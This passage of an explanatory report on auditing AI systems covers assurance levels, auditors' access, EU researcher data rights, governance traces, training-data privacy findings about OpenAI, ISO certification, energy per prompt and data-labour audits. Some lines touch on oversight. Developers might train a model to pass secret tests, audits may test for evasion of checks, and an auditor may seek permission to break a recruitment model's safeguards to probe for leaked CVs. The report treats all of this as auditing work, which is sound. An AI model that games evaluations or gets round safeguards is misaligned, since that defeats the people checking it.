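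The level of access they propose for application audits seems too low for a hiring product, though. One planned test of the hypothetical assistant is whether recruiters accept its ranking without reading the CVs. No level of access to the software would show this, so the auditor also needs access to the firm's staff.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit deserves on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The rating depends on the auditors' access, how long they worked and how much they had to take on trust, since an auditor could have white-box access for one afternoon and still learn very little.

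| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors check | What they take on trust | Feasibility, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, including versions with safety filters off; documents the company supplies; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Systems in more depth; a sample of the company's own tests, which the auditors repeat; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
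| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Computer hardware and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

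At AAL-1, an auditor can report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of a dangerous ability. At AAL-2, the auditor can add that the company ran the tests it described and followed its own rules for releasing the model. Neither level would reliably uncover deliberate fraud. AAL-3 would catch most concealment, and Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations in which the parties don't trust each other, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

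They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that released a system in the past year that was no more than three months behind the best at the time. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic suggests that AAL-2 is now feasible when a developer cooperates. The forecasts for the two highest levels, however, depended on early investment in methods that barely existed.

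A higher level also protects against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a developer may secure its public connection but leave the server that stores the model exposed. An auditor who tested only the public connection could call the company secure, even though a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards.

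The cost estimates are very uncertain and apply to audits of the largest developers. The hypothetical staffing firm would not need to spend $1 million, but its auditor can adopt the most useful part of the scheme by stating beside each finding what the auditor accepted without verifying.

### Contracts and user accounts

Auditors mostly get deep access through a contract. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each assessor and that the public rarely sees the terms. They add that developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what gets published. They recommend agreements that specify what the auditor may examine, how the auditor may store that material and when the company may withdraw access, with an independent mediator to settle disputes quickly.

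They think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditing standards already allow. That would be fair if the hypothetical staffing firm refused to show its own chat logs. It would be harsher on the model's developer, which may never have agreed to be audited by one of its customers.

Auditors can test a product without a contract by using it as any member of the public would. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the non-profit research group AlgorithmWatch tested the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Google had said that it would not show them for news or politics. But when AlgorithmWatch searched for information about the German government in September 2025, it got several summaries, some of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office.

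AlgorithmWatch's later searches on politics produced fewer summaries. It couldn't tell whether Google was responding to a complaint that AlgorithmWatch and other groups had sent to the German regulator, or had changed something for another reason. It also couldn't learn from its searches how many people read a summary and never visited a news site, because only Google had that figure.

### The right to request data under EU law

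The Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from the largest platforms and search engines, which will include ChatGPT from January 2027. Both are for research on systemic risks in the EU.

- Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company. The European Commission (2025) lists the conditions: they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the research requires.
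- Article 40(4) covers a company's internal data. A national regulator vets the researchers and then requests the data for them. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, adds that they must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

For a chatbot, the internal data is likely to be much more useful, because most conversations are private. AlgorithmWatch submitted a request under Article 40(4), about chatbots and the European elections, on 17 February 2024, when the right was supposed to take effect. The procedure opened 20 months late, in October 2025, and that week AlgorithmWatch asked the German regulator for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google, but the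 AlgorithmWatch press release they link to announces only a request.

A request can fail for reasons that have little to do with the research. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, which makes the final decision because TikTok's European base is in Ireland, refused the request on 19 February 2026.

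The application failed on five of the seven criteria. The team could not prove that its members worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The team had prepared the application like a bid for a research grant. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat such applications as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

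The Irish regulator also faces a long queue. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that it oversees 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines the Commission had designated at the time. Of 116 researchers who answered the regulator's survey, 103 planned to apply within a year, and they expected to make 602 requests. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, written after the regulator issued guidance in February 2026, notes that the regulator had not yet used its power to demand data. On 19 May the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A researcher who wants internal data about ChatGPT in 2027 should therefore expect a long wait.

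Neither right would help the auditor of the hypothetical recruitment assistant. The staffing firm is far too small for these rules to apply, and an auditor it pays would struggle to show independence from commercial interests.

### Donated and leaked data

People can also give auditors their own data. EU data protection law lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If 200 applicants to the hypothetical staffing firm requested their records and donated them, a researcher could compare how the assistant had treated each applicant, even without the firm's cooperation. But the copies may be incomplete, and the sample could exaggerate the problem because people who suspect unfair treatment are more likely to volunteer.

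Leaked documents can show what managers knew, which a test of the product cannot. But the leaker chooses what to leave out, and may lose their job for leaking them. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and even rewards, to detect when a company has withheld something. An auditor who receives a leaked document should take legal advice and look for a second source before relying on it.

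### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. If a model leaked, its developer could lose an advantage over competitors, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry information from one to another. Export controls may also stop foreign nationals from seeing some material.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from company takeovers, in which buyers inspect a rival's secrets before the deal is complete. The buyer's reviewers work in an isolated place or computer system, called a "clean room", and stay out of decisions where what they have seen would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work at the developer's office or on monitored laptops, with different people seeing different parts of the evidence. The Illinois rule that lets a developer forbid copying is a similar compromise.

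Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer who can see them might train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried using software called PySyft with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, so that each side could keep its material hidden from the other. So far they have used this setup only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

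Non-disclosure agreements make companies more willing to share their files, but a broad one could stop the auditor from publishing embarrassing findings. The agreement should therefore list the kinds of information that are secret and state that the auditor's findings are not among them.

Personal data needs different treatment because removing names, ages and photographs from CVs protects applicants but also removes the information an auditor needs to compare men with women or older people with younger ones. Koshiyama and colleagues describe this as a general conflict between privacy and fairness. For the hypothetical assistant, one member of the audit team could record each applicant's sex and age band, and the others would work only with coded CVs on the firm's own computers.

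### Permission to test, and the liability gap

A company's terms of service may forbid ordinary audit methods such as automated queries, fake accounts or attempts to break its safeguards. EU law now overrides some of these terms for public data on the largest platforms. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* summarises a Commission decision against the social network X, which says that a platform may not use its contracts to ban scraping (collecting public pages automatically) or set prices that restrict research. These rules don't protect someone who tests a private product such as the hypothetical assistant.

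Brundage and colleagues warn that the safe harbour they propose for good-faith auditors must not leave "a liability gap". Suppose that, while testing the hypothetical assistant, a researcher gets it to leak CVs and saves 300 applicants' details on a laptop that is then stolen. If the safe harbour blocked every claim against the researcher, the applicants could not sue the person who had been careless with their data. The staffing firm might also blame the researcher and escape responsibility for its own poor security.

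But a safe harbour can be narrow. It could block claims over the testing itself, such as for breach of the terms of service, without excusing carelessness or reducing the firm's liability for its product.

This mostly answers the objection. But the proposed protection depends on following established practice, and AI auditing has little of it, so researchers might learn only in court whether they qualified. The protection would be more dependable if specific rules required researchers to use invented applicants where possible and, if they reach a real person's data, to stop, delete the data and tell the company. The rules should also forbid companies from closing a researcher's account in retaliation, since that can end a study without a lawsuit.

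### What the recruitment assistant's auditor should ask for

The auditor of the hypothetical assistant should agree on this list with the staffing firm before signing the contract, because access is harder to negotiate after an embarrassing finding.

| Access | Who grants it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A test copy of the assistant, with room for thousands of queries | The firm | Comparing CVs that differ in one detail; testing adverts and chat answers |
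| The firm's instructions to the model, with a record of changes | The firm | Finding the cause of a skewed ranking |
| A year of coded CVs and rankings, with recruiters' decisions | The firm | Comparing real results between groups |
| Chat records, and the correct pay, deadlines and conditions | The firm | Counting wrong answers and looking for leaked data |
| Logs of which CVs recruiters opened, interviews with them, and time in the office | The firm | Finding out whether people still read the CVs near the bottom |
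| Written permission to try to break the model's safeguards | The developer | Testing for leaks without breaching the firm's contract |
| The model's version, notice of changes, and results of any hiring-bias tests | The developer | Knowing when the findings expire and what caused a fault |
| Records of electricity use and data work | The developer | Covering harms that no product test can show |

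The auditor doesn't need the model's parameters or code. These might help explain a skewed ranking, but they are the developer's most closely guarded secrets, and the firm could not change them anyway.

The auditor needs to check that the test copy matches the live assistant. Sending the same 100 invented CVs to both should reveal any large difference. Each CV should be sent several times, because a single run could differ by chance. If the firm allows tests only on the copy, the auditor should list the match in the report as an unverified assumption.

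## Examining the developer's decisions and records

A governance auditor reads the developer's files, talks to its staff and follows particular decisions through the records to find out whether anyone there knew about a problem before release, or had the power to do something about it. Tests of the model can't establish this, though they can reveal the problem itself, for example that the model ranks women below equally qualified men.

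Suppose that the developer of the model behind the hypothetical recruitment assistant has hired a governance auditor of its own and opened its files.

### The five stages of an internal audit

Much of the procedure comes from companies' internal audits. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out five stages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) for an internal team to complete before the company launches a product. They drew on practices in aerospace, finance and medicine. American makers of medical devices, for example, must keep a design history file, which documents how they developed a device and what risks they considered.

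1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could affect and what similar products have done. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who is building the product, interview those people and start a list of ways it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the necessary documents exist, including descriptions of the data and the model.
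4. **Testing.** They try to cause the failures on the list, then rate each one by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and file everything in a design history. The company may decide to abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues demonstrate the method on invented projects, including a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Even for this seemingly harmless product, the list of failures includes excluding people with autism and people from cultures with different smiling habits. According to the description of the training data, about 78% of the people in it were 45 or younger. Because the project is invented, it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the method finds faults.

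Internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. If they judge a product by the company's own principles, those principles may be vague. An outside auditor can use the same documents and apply stricter criteria.

### Documents first, then interviews

Mökander and colleagues give the governance auditor three tasks, which they regard as a minimum. Each can turn into a paper exercise.

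| Task | Evidence that counts | A paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the governance structures are adequate | A release that staff delayed or changed because of a test result | A review committee that has a charter but has never recorded a disagreement |
| Create a record of how the developer built the model | Dated test logs, data inventories and design choices that match the released version | A summary that somebody wrote from memory after the release |
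| Map who answers for what | Named people who can describe their duties and have the power to carry them out | A chart that makes an ethics team responsible for every risk but lets it stop nothing |

The auditor first asks for the organisation chart, policies, release checklists, meeting minutes, incident reports and logs of concerns that staff raised with managers. The same request should cover records of electricity use and data work.

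Auditors need to know the date of each document because developers change their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of leading developers, urges Anthropic to reverse a retreat from earlier commitments about pausing. An auditor who read only the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy could judge an older decision by a rule that wasn't in force when the decision was made.

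Some documents will be missing. Raji and colleagues say that an internal auditor can sometimes make the product team write them afterwards. This helps the next audit, but an outside auditor should label such a document as a reconstruction, because people who know how a decision turned out may remember better reasons for it than they had at the time.

Auditors then use interviews to learn how far practice differs from policy. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists, and the advice suits interviews too. "Tell me about the last release you delayed" will produce more information than "Do you follow the release policy?" Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor needs to know how staff produced each document and what incentives the writers had. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to keep accountability separate from blame. This helps the audit as well as the staff,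 because an engineer who expects punishment for a mistake has good reason not to disclose it.

### A bias finding, followed from test to release

The auditor of the hypothetical developer picks one finding and follows it through the records:

| Date | What happened | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A tester compares 400 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year career break. The model prefers the CV without the break in 276 pairs (69%). She rates the finding "high". | Raw test log and issue tracker |
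| 9 March | A product manager lowers the rating to "medium", commenting that hiring is not an intended use. | Edit history of the issue tracker |
| 12 March | The release committee sees a slide that reports no open "high" findings on bias, and approves the release. | Slides and minutes |
| 14 March | The developer releases the model and writes that its bias is in line with earlier models. | Published documentation and its drafts |
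| 2 April | The sales team signs a contract with the staffing firm, which plans to rank CVs. | Customer records |

Nobody broke the hypothetical developer's rules, because its policy sends every "high" finding on discrimination to the committee but doesn't restrict who may lower a rating. In interviews, the tester says that nobody told her about the change, and the committee's chair says he would have asked for a warning to customers. The auditor therefore reports that one person with a launch date to meet could keep a finding from the people responsible for judging it. Requiring a second signature on every lowered rating would be an easy fix.

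If the committee had seen the 69% figure and released the model anyway, with written reasons, the control would have worked, although outsiders could still object to the decision.

One trace doesn't show whether the fault is common, so the auditor draws a random sample of other lowered ratings. If something was hidden from the committee in one in ten of them, a sample of 10 would include no such case about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a sample of 25 about 7% of the time.

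The auditor should draw the sample from the testers' raw logs, because a list of findings supplied by the developer may already leave out the ones that disappeared. It also helps to take a claim from the published documentation and ask for the test behind it.

### Who answers for what

In the hypothetical trace, the product manager believed that customers were responsible for any use in hiring, but the staffing firm could just as easily believe that the developer had tested for that use. A map of responsibilities therefore has to include people outside the developer's staff.

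Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, a processor acts on a controller's instructions, and joint controllers decide together. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that these roles may be harder to assign in generative AI, where separate organisations can process data for different purposes.

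Developers often try to settle the matter in their terms of use. According to the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), such terms give assurance only if the developer can demonstrate that they contain effective data protection requirements and that these requirements are met. The same test works for other harms. If the hypothetical developer's terms require a person to review every rejected applicant, the auditor should ask how many customers the developer has checked for compliance. If it has checked none, the clause mostly protects the developer in a lawsuit.

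The auditor can also test the map by sending in a complaint about a skewed ranking, as a customer would, and seeing who replies and how long it takes.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

For the record of how a developer built its model, Mökander and colleagues recommend three kinds of document:

- A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, how the developer built it and how well it works for different groups of people.
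- A datasheet describes a dataset, including how somebody collected it, whether it concerns people and whether anyone reviewed the ethics. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where a datasheet lists what a component can do.
- A system card describes the whole system, including the filters and instructions around the model.

They cite Meta's detailed notes on OPT, a language model, as a good example of training documentation.

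The main weakness of all three documents is that the developer writes them and decides what to leave out. Brundage and colleagues find that system cards differ widely in how they describe outside testing. The cards often omit the methods and sometimes don't name the testers. The documents also go out of date whenever the developer loosens a filter, connects a new tool or changes the model's instructions.

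These documents also describe a model better than they explain how the company chose it. The design history that Raji and colleagues propose would help an auditor reconstruct the key decisions.

An auditor should check each statement in a card. If a developer writes that it tested for bias in 12 languages, the auditor asks for the test logs for all 12. If the developer can find only nine, the auditor reports that it has logs for nine languages.

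### Where the training data came from

The auditor asks the developer for an inventory of every dataset used in training and compares it with the data on the company's servers. The developer has to explain anything missing from the inventory. For each source, the auditor then checks how the developer obtained the data, what permission it had to use the data, and what personal information the data contains.

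In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta reported in detail on how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of the data for the initial training came from automatically copying publicly accessible websites. OpenAI had removed duplicates and a few categories, such as pornographic sites, but the sources included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, politics and children.

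OpenAI argued that it had implied consent to use this material. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators disagreed, because some of the information was likely to be sensitive and people could not reasonably have expected such a new use of their posts. They also pointed out that "publicly available" is a defined legal term that does not cover everything anyone can read online, so a developer cannot establish consent just by saying that the material was on the open web.

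Auditors need to check copyright separately. A licence to display an article may not cover training on it, and how the developer got its copy also matters. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. An auditor would have needed records of purchases and downloads to identify the pirated copies, because a list of titles doesn't show how each copy was obtained.

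OpenAI told the regulators that it now uses a filter to mask names, telephone numbers and other personal details before training. An auditor could test such a filter by planting 1,000 invented names and numbers in the raw data and counting how many get through. If a dataset began with a billion personal details, a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave ten million. The auditor would have to test the finished model to find out whether it repeats any of them.

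The auditor should also submit a few deletion requests. OpenAI says it cannot yet remove a person's details from a trained model. Instead, it blocks them from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training. It does this only when it can verify that the details belong to the person who asked, which may be impossible for somebody with a common name.

### What else the Canadian regulators found

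The investigation examined much of what a governance audit would, although its criteria came from privacy law. According to the full report, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the regulators read long submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed employees, partly at the company's headquarters, and tested ChatGPT themselves between November 2023 and May 2024. They then sent OpenAI their preliminary findings and considered its reply.

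| Subject | Finding about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | What OpenAI has done or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | OpenAI gathered more personal information than it needed | A filter that masks personal details before training |
| Openness | OpenAI did not explain clearly what kinds of sources it used | Plainer explanations, and a notice before signed-out users' first prompt |
| Accuracy | OpenAI tested answers on subjects such as maths and history, but not the general accuracy of what ChatGPT said about people | Web searches that cite sources; factual tests for GPT-5 |
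| Access | People could not easily get or understand the data OpenAI held about them | Clearer data exports |
| Retention | OpenAI released the models without a final policy on deleting personal information | Formal retention schedules |

The regulators also examined the decision to launch ChatGPT in November 2022. They quote a co-founder who told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's biggest concern was the model's tendency to make things up. OpenAI released it after checking that it seemed somewhat more factual and safe than other models, "according to our limited evaluations". This was a weak standard, because a model can be more factual and safe than others and still invent a criminal record for someone.

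However, the quotation is not a full trace. It comes from a magazine interview, and the regulators say they used public sources for illustration and context, not as evidence. An auditor would want the test results, the names of the people who saw them and the record of the approval.

OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the laws in most respects. The regulators reached different conclusions from the same evidence because their laws differ. The federal commissioner, who can only make recommendations, considers the complaint conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved because models built on scraped data break their consent rules, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. Quebec considers some issues conditionally resolved and others unresolved. OpenAI must send all four regulators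 quarterly reports until it has kept its promises.

The investigation began in spring 2023 and took three years. By the time the report appeared, OpenAI had retired both models. The regulators did not test the newer models, so their favourable view of the new safeguards seems to depend largely on what OpenAI told them. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing a company's governance every six to twelve months.

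METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes another outside assessment, which used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but concerned catastrophic risks.

### What an ISO certificate shows

Many developers have chosen certification. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. BSI, which sells certification, says the standard provides for defined responsibilities, a clear purpose and scope, and documented decisions.

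Two more standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists competence, consistency and impartiality among the standard's aims. Some certificates were issued before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025, but describes certification as credible only from the second half of that year, once ISO/IEC 42006 was in place.

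The think tank CEPA says Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A certificate is evidence that an outside auditor examined the company's process for managing AI risks and found it met the standard. As CEPA points out, it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that Gemini is free from bias.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so two certified companies could handle the same bias finding quite differently. OpenAI holds a certificate, and Canadian regulators found that it had trained models without valid consent. These facts are compatible because the regulators examined models from 2022 and 2023, and a certificate covers a management system.

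Certificates also differ in scope. Google's covers its cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app, while IBM's covers the management system for its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. The hypothetical staffing firm should check that its developer's certificate covers the model it pays for. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the developer lists the controls it has chosen and explains why it left others out. Companies usually publish the certificate without the auditor's detailed findings, so this statement may be the most informative document a customer can get.

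### Which harms a governance audit can reach

Mökander and colleagues expect governance audits to reduce two kinds of harm directly. Auditors can make deliberate misuse harder by reviewing the rules on who may use a model, and can reduce leaks of personal information by reviewing the training data and methods. The researchers expect only an indirect effect on discrimination, misinformation and the harms that arise when people trust a humanlike system too much.

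The Canadian findings support them on personal information, since nobody could have discovered the unfinished deletion policy by questioning ChatGPT. The effect on misinformation may be more direct than they suggest. The regulators found that an accuracy test was missing, and OpenAI has since introduced tests that include questions about people, although it might have done so anyway.

Discrimination fits their view better. The auditor of the hypothetical developer can prove that a manager withheld a finding about career breaks from the committee, but can't tell how many applicants lost a chance at a job as a result. That number depends on what the staffing firm built and how its recruiters use it.

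The hypothetical staffing firm should answer some of the same questions, even though Mökander and colleagues leave deployers out of their governance audits. Someone at the firm wrote the assistant's instructions on what to look for in a CV. The firm's auditor can ask who approved them, what test results that person saw and who has changed them since. This should take an afternoon in a firm of that size.

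## Measuring environmental and labour costs

An auditor could send the hypothetical recruitment assistant 10,000 CVs without learning how much electricity it used or who had labelled its training data. The assistant would rank a CV the same way whether the data centre ran on coal or wind, and whether the labellers earned $2 an hour or $20. Asking the model doesn't help, because it has no access to electricity readings and will answer from its training data.

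The evidence is in the developer's records, and developers now publish less of it than they did in 2022. The auditor therefore has to ask for meter readings, prompt counts, electricity contracts, hardware inventories, training logs, and the invoices and contracts of every company that supplied data work.

### What counts as the energy of a prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the Gemini assistant from inside Google, where they all worked. They recorded the power drawn by every machine assigned to Gemini, including machines that stood idle in case of a rush, and divided by the number of prompts:

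energy per prompt = energy used by the machines × PUE / number of prompts

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part used by its computing equipment. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overhead add 9% to the electricity the computing equipment uses.

The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and overhead 0.02 Wh each. Elsworth and colleagues also used the narrower method of many benchmarks, counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 Wh.

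The carbon figure depends on how the company counts its electricity. With the market-based method, it gets credit for the clean power it has bought. With the location-based method, it uses the mix of power on the local grids. In 2024 Google's data centres averaged 94 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour (kWh) by the first method and 345 by the second. Multiplying the energy by each average gives these results for one prompt:

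| What is counted | Energy | Carbon after clean-power purchases | Carbon on local grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone, in the most efficient data centres | 0.10 Wh | 0.009 g | 0.035 g |
| All machines, idle capacity and overhead | 0.24 Wh | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| The same, plus 0.010 g for making the hardware and for direct emissions | 0.24 Wh | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

The largest carbon figure is ten times the smallest for the same data centre operations. Google's published figure of 0.03 g covers a wide range of equipment but uses the lower average for emissions from electricity.

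An auditor should publish both averages. The market-based one credits a company for the clean power it pays for, but it can make a data centre look clean even when its local grid burns gas. The 345 g figure is an average across Google's sites, so neighbours of a particular data centre can't use it to find out what powers that centre.

Google's study leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside its data centres. Its water figure of 0.26 millilitres (about five drops) covers cooling but not the water that power stations use.

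### Why Mistral's figure is so much higher

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that a 400-token reply from the French company's assistant produces 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent and consumes 45 ml of water. The consultancy Carbone 4 made the assessment with support from the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The carbon figure is about 35 times Google's and the water figure about 170 times.

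A buyer can't conclude from this that Gemini is 35 times cleaner, because Mistral used the location-based method. By that method, Google's figure rises to 0.093 g and the ratio falls to about 12. The remaining gap could come from longer replies, less efficient machines or different estimates for hardware. Mistral concedes that it had to approximate a significant part of its total because nobody had a reliable inventory of what goes into making AI chips. Its water figure also includes effects further up the supply chain, such as manufacturing.

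Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for its model Mistral Large 2. It calls this the footprint of training, but dates it "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear whether the total includes use of the model. An auditor with access to the training logs could check this quickly.

If the whole amount came from training, it would equal the carbon from about 18 billion replies. Spread over one billion replies, it would add 20 g to each, and over 100 billion, only 0.2 g. A per-reply figure that includes training therefore depends on how many replies the model produces. It is better to report training separately, as Mistral recommends. Mistral would let developers keep the ratio of use to life-cycle impact private, but publishing its own ratio would have clarified how much of the amount came from training.

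### From one prompt to a year

Suppose that the hypothetical staffing firm ranks 200,000 CVs and answers 300,000 chat questions a year, that each takes one request to the model, and that each request uses 0.24 Wh. Then

500,000 × 0.24 Wh = 120,000 Wh = 120 kWh a year

This would run a 100-watt television for 1,200 hours. It corresponds to about 11 kg of CO₂ at Google's lower average and 41 kg at the higher one, not counting hardware.

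The weakest assumption is the 0.24 Wh. The firm may use another developer's model, and processing a long CV takes more computation than answering a short question. Google's figure is also a median, which its researchers chose because a few heavy prompts distort the average, but a yearly total requires the average. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimates that a typical session in which a model works as an agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session. If a tenth of the firm's requests were that heavy, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.86 Wh and the yearly total 432 kWh.

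The figure also goes out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so a median prompt a year earlier would have used about 8 Wh.

Small amounts of energy per prompt can add up to a large total for a developer. A hypothetical service that answered a billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use about 88 million kWh a year.

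### Estimates without meter readings

At the end of September 2026, no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). That month, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating the missing figures. Its researchers measured the energy use of more than 20 open models on known hardware, in over 2,400 test runs. They then estimated each closed model's energy use from the measurements of the open models that performed most like it.

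In CLEER's estimates, the choice of model could change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold. Price was an imperfect guide to energy use, because the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one comparison in five. Gemini runs on Google's own chips, so CLEER had to anchor its estimate for Gemini to Google's published figure and is therefore not an independent check on Google.

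CLEER's carbon results also depend on a boundary choice. By default, Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes that on-site gas generators supply the power, emitting 640 g per kWh, and that PUE is 1.45. Users can change both assumptions. For the same energy used by the machines, the defaults give about nine times as much carbon from electricity as Google's averages do.

Estimates of energy use vary widely even when anyone can run the model. Elsworth and colleagues found that two measurements of the open model Llama 3.1 (70B) differed sixfold because their methods and boundaries differed. The published estimates they collected for a chat prompt ranged from about 0.3 to 7 Wh, but covered different models and prompt lengths.

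For the staffing firm's 500,000 requests, that range gives 150 to 3,500 kWh a year. The carbon intensity of electricity varies from 94 to 640 g per kWh, so the resulting emissions could be anywhere from 14 kg to 2.2 tonnes. That range is too wide for an auditor to use in choosing between two suppliers, but the firm's own use is modest even at the upper end.

### Figures quoted without a boundary

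The most common failure in environmental reporting is to give a per-prompt figure without the information needed to interpret it. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 Wh. As Elsworth and colleagues point out, he didn't explain what the figure covered or how it was measured, so it can't be reliably compared with Google's 0.24 Wh.

The errors can grow when others reuse such numbers. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) assumes that a Gemini model uses 0.50 Wh per document, and justifies this by citing Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt. It then multiplies by 1.09 for overhead, which Google's figure already included. For carbon, it applies Google's 0.03 g per prompt to each document, although a document uses more than twice the energy, and gets 150 g of CO₂ a day for 5,000 documents. On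 local grids, the same energy would produce about 940 g.

A figure can support a comparison only if its source gives the model, the month, the type of task, the equipment included, the electricity average used, and whether the number is a median or a mean.

### Who does the data work

Data workers label pictures and text, rate a model's answers and remove harmful material. Some work in the offices of outsourcing companies, such as Sama in Kenya and Uganda or Appen in the Philippines. Others freelance on platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to the American company Scale AI and has about 900,000 freelancers.

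Data labelling drew wide attention in January 2023, when *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on the outsourced labellers who had helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Data workers in richer countries also face low pay and unpaid waiting. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes both in the United States, along with unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection.

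Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford that rates employers, warns that labour risks can stay hidden across several tiers of suppliers, platforms and contractors. An auditor should start from the developer's invoices and follow each one until it reaches the people who did the work. At every tier the auditor needs both records and workers' accounts:

| Subject | Records | What workers can add |
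|---|---|---|
| Pay | Payroll and contracts | Time spent waiting for tasks or redoing them without pay |
| Hours | Rosters and login times | Pressure to stay late |
| Disturbing material | Task logs by type of content | Nightmares, and whether protective tools are usable |
| Psychological support | Counselling contracts and attendance totals | Whether they can go during paid hours and without fear |
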